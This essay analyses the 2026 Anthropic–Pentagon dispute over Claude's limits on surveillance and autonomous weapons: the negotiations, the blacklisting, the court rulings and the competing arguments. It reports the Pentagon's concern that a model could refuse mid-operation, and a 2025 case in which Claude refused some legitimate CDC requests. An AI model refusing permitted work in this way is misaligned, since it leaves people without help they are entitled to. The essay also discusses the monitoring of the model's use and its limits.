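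In emails described in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance. His example, reported by Tom's Hardware, was that the government can buy data on people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a profile of each person. Parnell and Amodei could therefore both oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether the Pentagon may build such profiles from purchased data.

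### A telephone call during an attack

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Amodei that Anthropic's limits were "just not workable". He also worried about who would decide in an emergency. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States and was outraged by his answer.

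Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic offered the exception to make its rule less rigid, but gave the Pentagon good reason to worry about depending on a supplier to answer the telephone during a missile attack.

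Two other suppliers, OpenAI and xAI, had reportedly agreed to "any lawful use", according to The Verge Today's *Ai vs the pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines*. OpenAI's terms may have been more complicated. Judge Lin's order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on and that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The order does not explain how this layer worked.

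### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", presumably because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

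On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. No American company had received one before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the defence department). Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

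Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Struck down the designation under the other law, the ban across the government and the ban on dealings with contractors |
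| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

The courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, as well as about the wording of two laws. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation and considered the designation a reasonable response to the company's refusal.

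Judge Lin and the majority in Washington also concentrated on different technical risks. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Judge Lin found that the company could not do this, because it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The majority in Washington took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. That could happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening, if the model had been trained to refuse certain requests.

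In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that unwanted refusals are possible, but it is little evidence of how often the military version would refuse. The Pentagon could measure this by giving that version thousands of realistic requests before using it. The Pentagon already tests each new version, and Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why such tests would be insufficient to find hidden biases.

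Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or what the contract should have allowed. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier injunction was also pending in October. No later ruling had been reported by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider bans were not in force.

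The ruling may also affect what other suppliers say in public. Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop that 17 former officials told the court it would "threaten all defense contractors". Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes. If so, the public will hear less about the limits suppliers ask for and why armed forces reject them.

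### The case for letting the law decide

The argument for "all lawful uses" starts with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and Congress can change the law or refuse to pay for a weapon. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael likewise argued that the government should have the final say.

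People who support Anthropic's limits might object to those other suppliers could set. A company could forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or to investigate war crimes by a government it admires. If suppliers are entitled to impose conditions on military operations, it is hard to explain why only cautious suppliers should have that right.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over its lawful uses. Suppose an air defence planning system contains models from four companies, each with its own definition of "autonomous". Its operators would have to follow the strictest definition at every step or remember which rule applied to which component. A single legal standard would be easier to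 teach and obey.

Permitting "all lawful uses" relies too heavily on the law. It leaves many value judgements to the customer, even though it sounds like a neutral rule. The law of armed conflict does not specify how often a model may mistake a civilian for a fighter. Laws on surveillance may predate the technology that makes a practice dangerous. The armed forces' own lawyers decide what is lawful in day-to-day work, often in secret.

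### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. Few people would say that a parachute maker was vetoing military strategy if it refused to sell a canopy for dropping vehicles because it knew the canopy tears under heavy loads.

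A company may also object on grounds of conscience. A law that permits a use doesn't oblige anyone to help with it, and a company can leave the decision to an elected government without agreeing to carry it out. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier.

This is a strong reply to the argument from democracy, as long as the Pentagon can use other suppliers. Hegseth said that it had many. In that case, a refusal mostly changes who does the work, because another company will accept the terms. If no other model is as good, a supplier's limits matter most, because a refusal can prevent a use, but they are also hardest to defend democratically, because a private company then holds something close to a veto.

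The argument from the supplier's knowledge of its product is also incomplete, because the public accounts of Anthropic's position give no error rate at which Claude would be reliable enough. A parachute maker, by contrast, can publish the load at which the canopy tears, and the army can test it.

The two sides could have made this part of their dispute testable. For example, they could have agreed to lift the limit once the system chose a wrong target in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the trials were independent and resembled real conditions, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the system met this threshold, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Elected officials have the better claim to decide how many errors are acceptable, but the developer may know better whether the trials would expose the model's weaknesses. A test would not have helped with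 surveillance, because Anthropic objected to its purpose.

### What makes a weapon autonomous?

Fortune suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". The limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" is an example. Anthropic accepted "partially autonomous weapons" such as those in use in Ukraine, and Parnell rejected weapons "that operate without human involvement", but neither phrase specifies what the human has to do. The table gives three possible readings and what each would require of the engineers.

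| A weapon is autonomous if | To avoid being autonomous, it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody approves the particular target | A recorded approval for each target, and software that holds fire if the link fails |
| Nobody can stop the attack | A live view of the target, and a stop command that arrives in time |
| Nobody gave the weapon its task | A record of who launched it, with limits on the area, the time and the kind of target |

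An armed force could choose the third reading. Almost no weapon would then count as autonomous, because a person usually launches it, and the limit would have little effect. A cautious supplier could choose the first reading, which could rule out some missile defences. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. If 20 arrived together, an operator who had to approve each interception would have about three seconds per missile.

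The word "lethal" might exempt an interceptor from the limit when it destroys an uncrewed missile, since that usually kills nobody. The engineers would then have to make sure that the system could not fire at a crewed aircraft without approval. But if "lethal" describes the weapon instead of its target, any interceptor that could kill someone would count as lethal. Michael seemed to reject a related distinction when he wrote that, in his world, there was no difference between defensive and offensive weapons.

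A third ambiguity in the term "lethal autonomous warfare" is how directly Claude must contribute to an attack for the limit to apply. For example, Claude might summarise intelligence reports, and other software might use the summaries to draw up a list of targets for a drone. If the limit covers only direct control of weapons, engineers need to block Claude from sending a command to fire. If it covers any contribution to an autonomous attack, they also have to track where the summaries go and require a person's approval before a drone acts on them.

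Even a precise limit would have been difficult to enforce, because the limits were purely contractual and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version assigned risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitoring could not block anything. The Pentagon would have been the main judge of whether it was keeping its promise. An independent inspector with security clearance could have checked the records, which would have given Anthropic some assurance without involving it in operations.

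### Who was missing from the negotiations

Amodei and Michael exchanged most of the known proposals by email. Each side had interests besides the values it defended. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web cites reports that Michael held stock in Anthropic's competitor xAI. These interests are a reason to want more people involved in such decisions, though they don't show that either man was insincere.

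No operators appear in the negotiations described in the undisputed facts of Judge Lin's order. Operators might have explained how quickly they have to act and what they would do if the model refused a request. American citizens had a stake in both limits. The government could claim to represent them because they had elected it, and Anthropic could claim to protect them from surveillance, but neither had asked them about the clauses. Surveys suggest that people are especially reluctant to accept machines that kill without a human decision, but this finding would not have settled which definition of "autonomous" the negotiators should use.

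More groups took part once the dispute reached the courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, technology associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These groups could argue about the government's actions, but it was too late for them to help draft the contract.

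People in conflict zones had the least protection. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A family in a country where American forces were fighting could therefore have its messages analysed with Claude under either side's terms. The limit on autonomous weapons might have protected that family, but only if someone had settled what "autonomous" meant.
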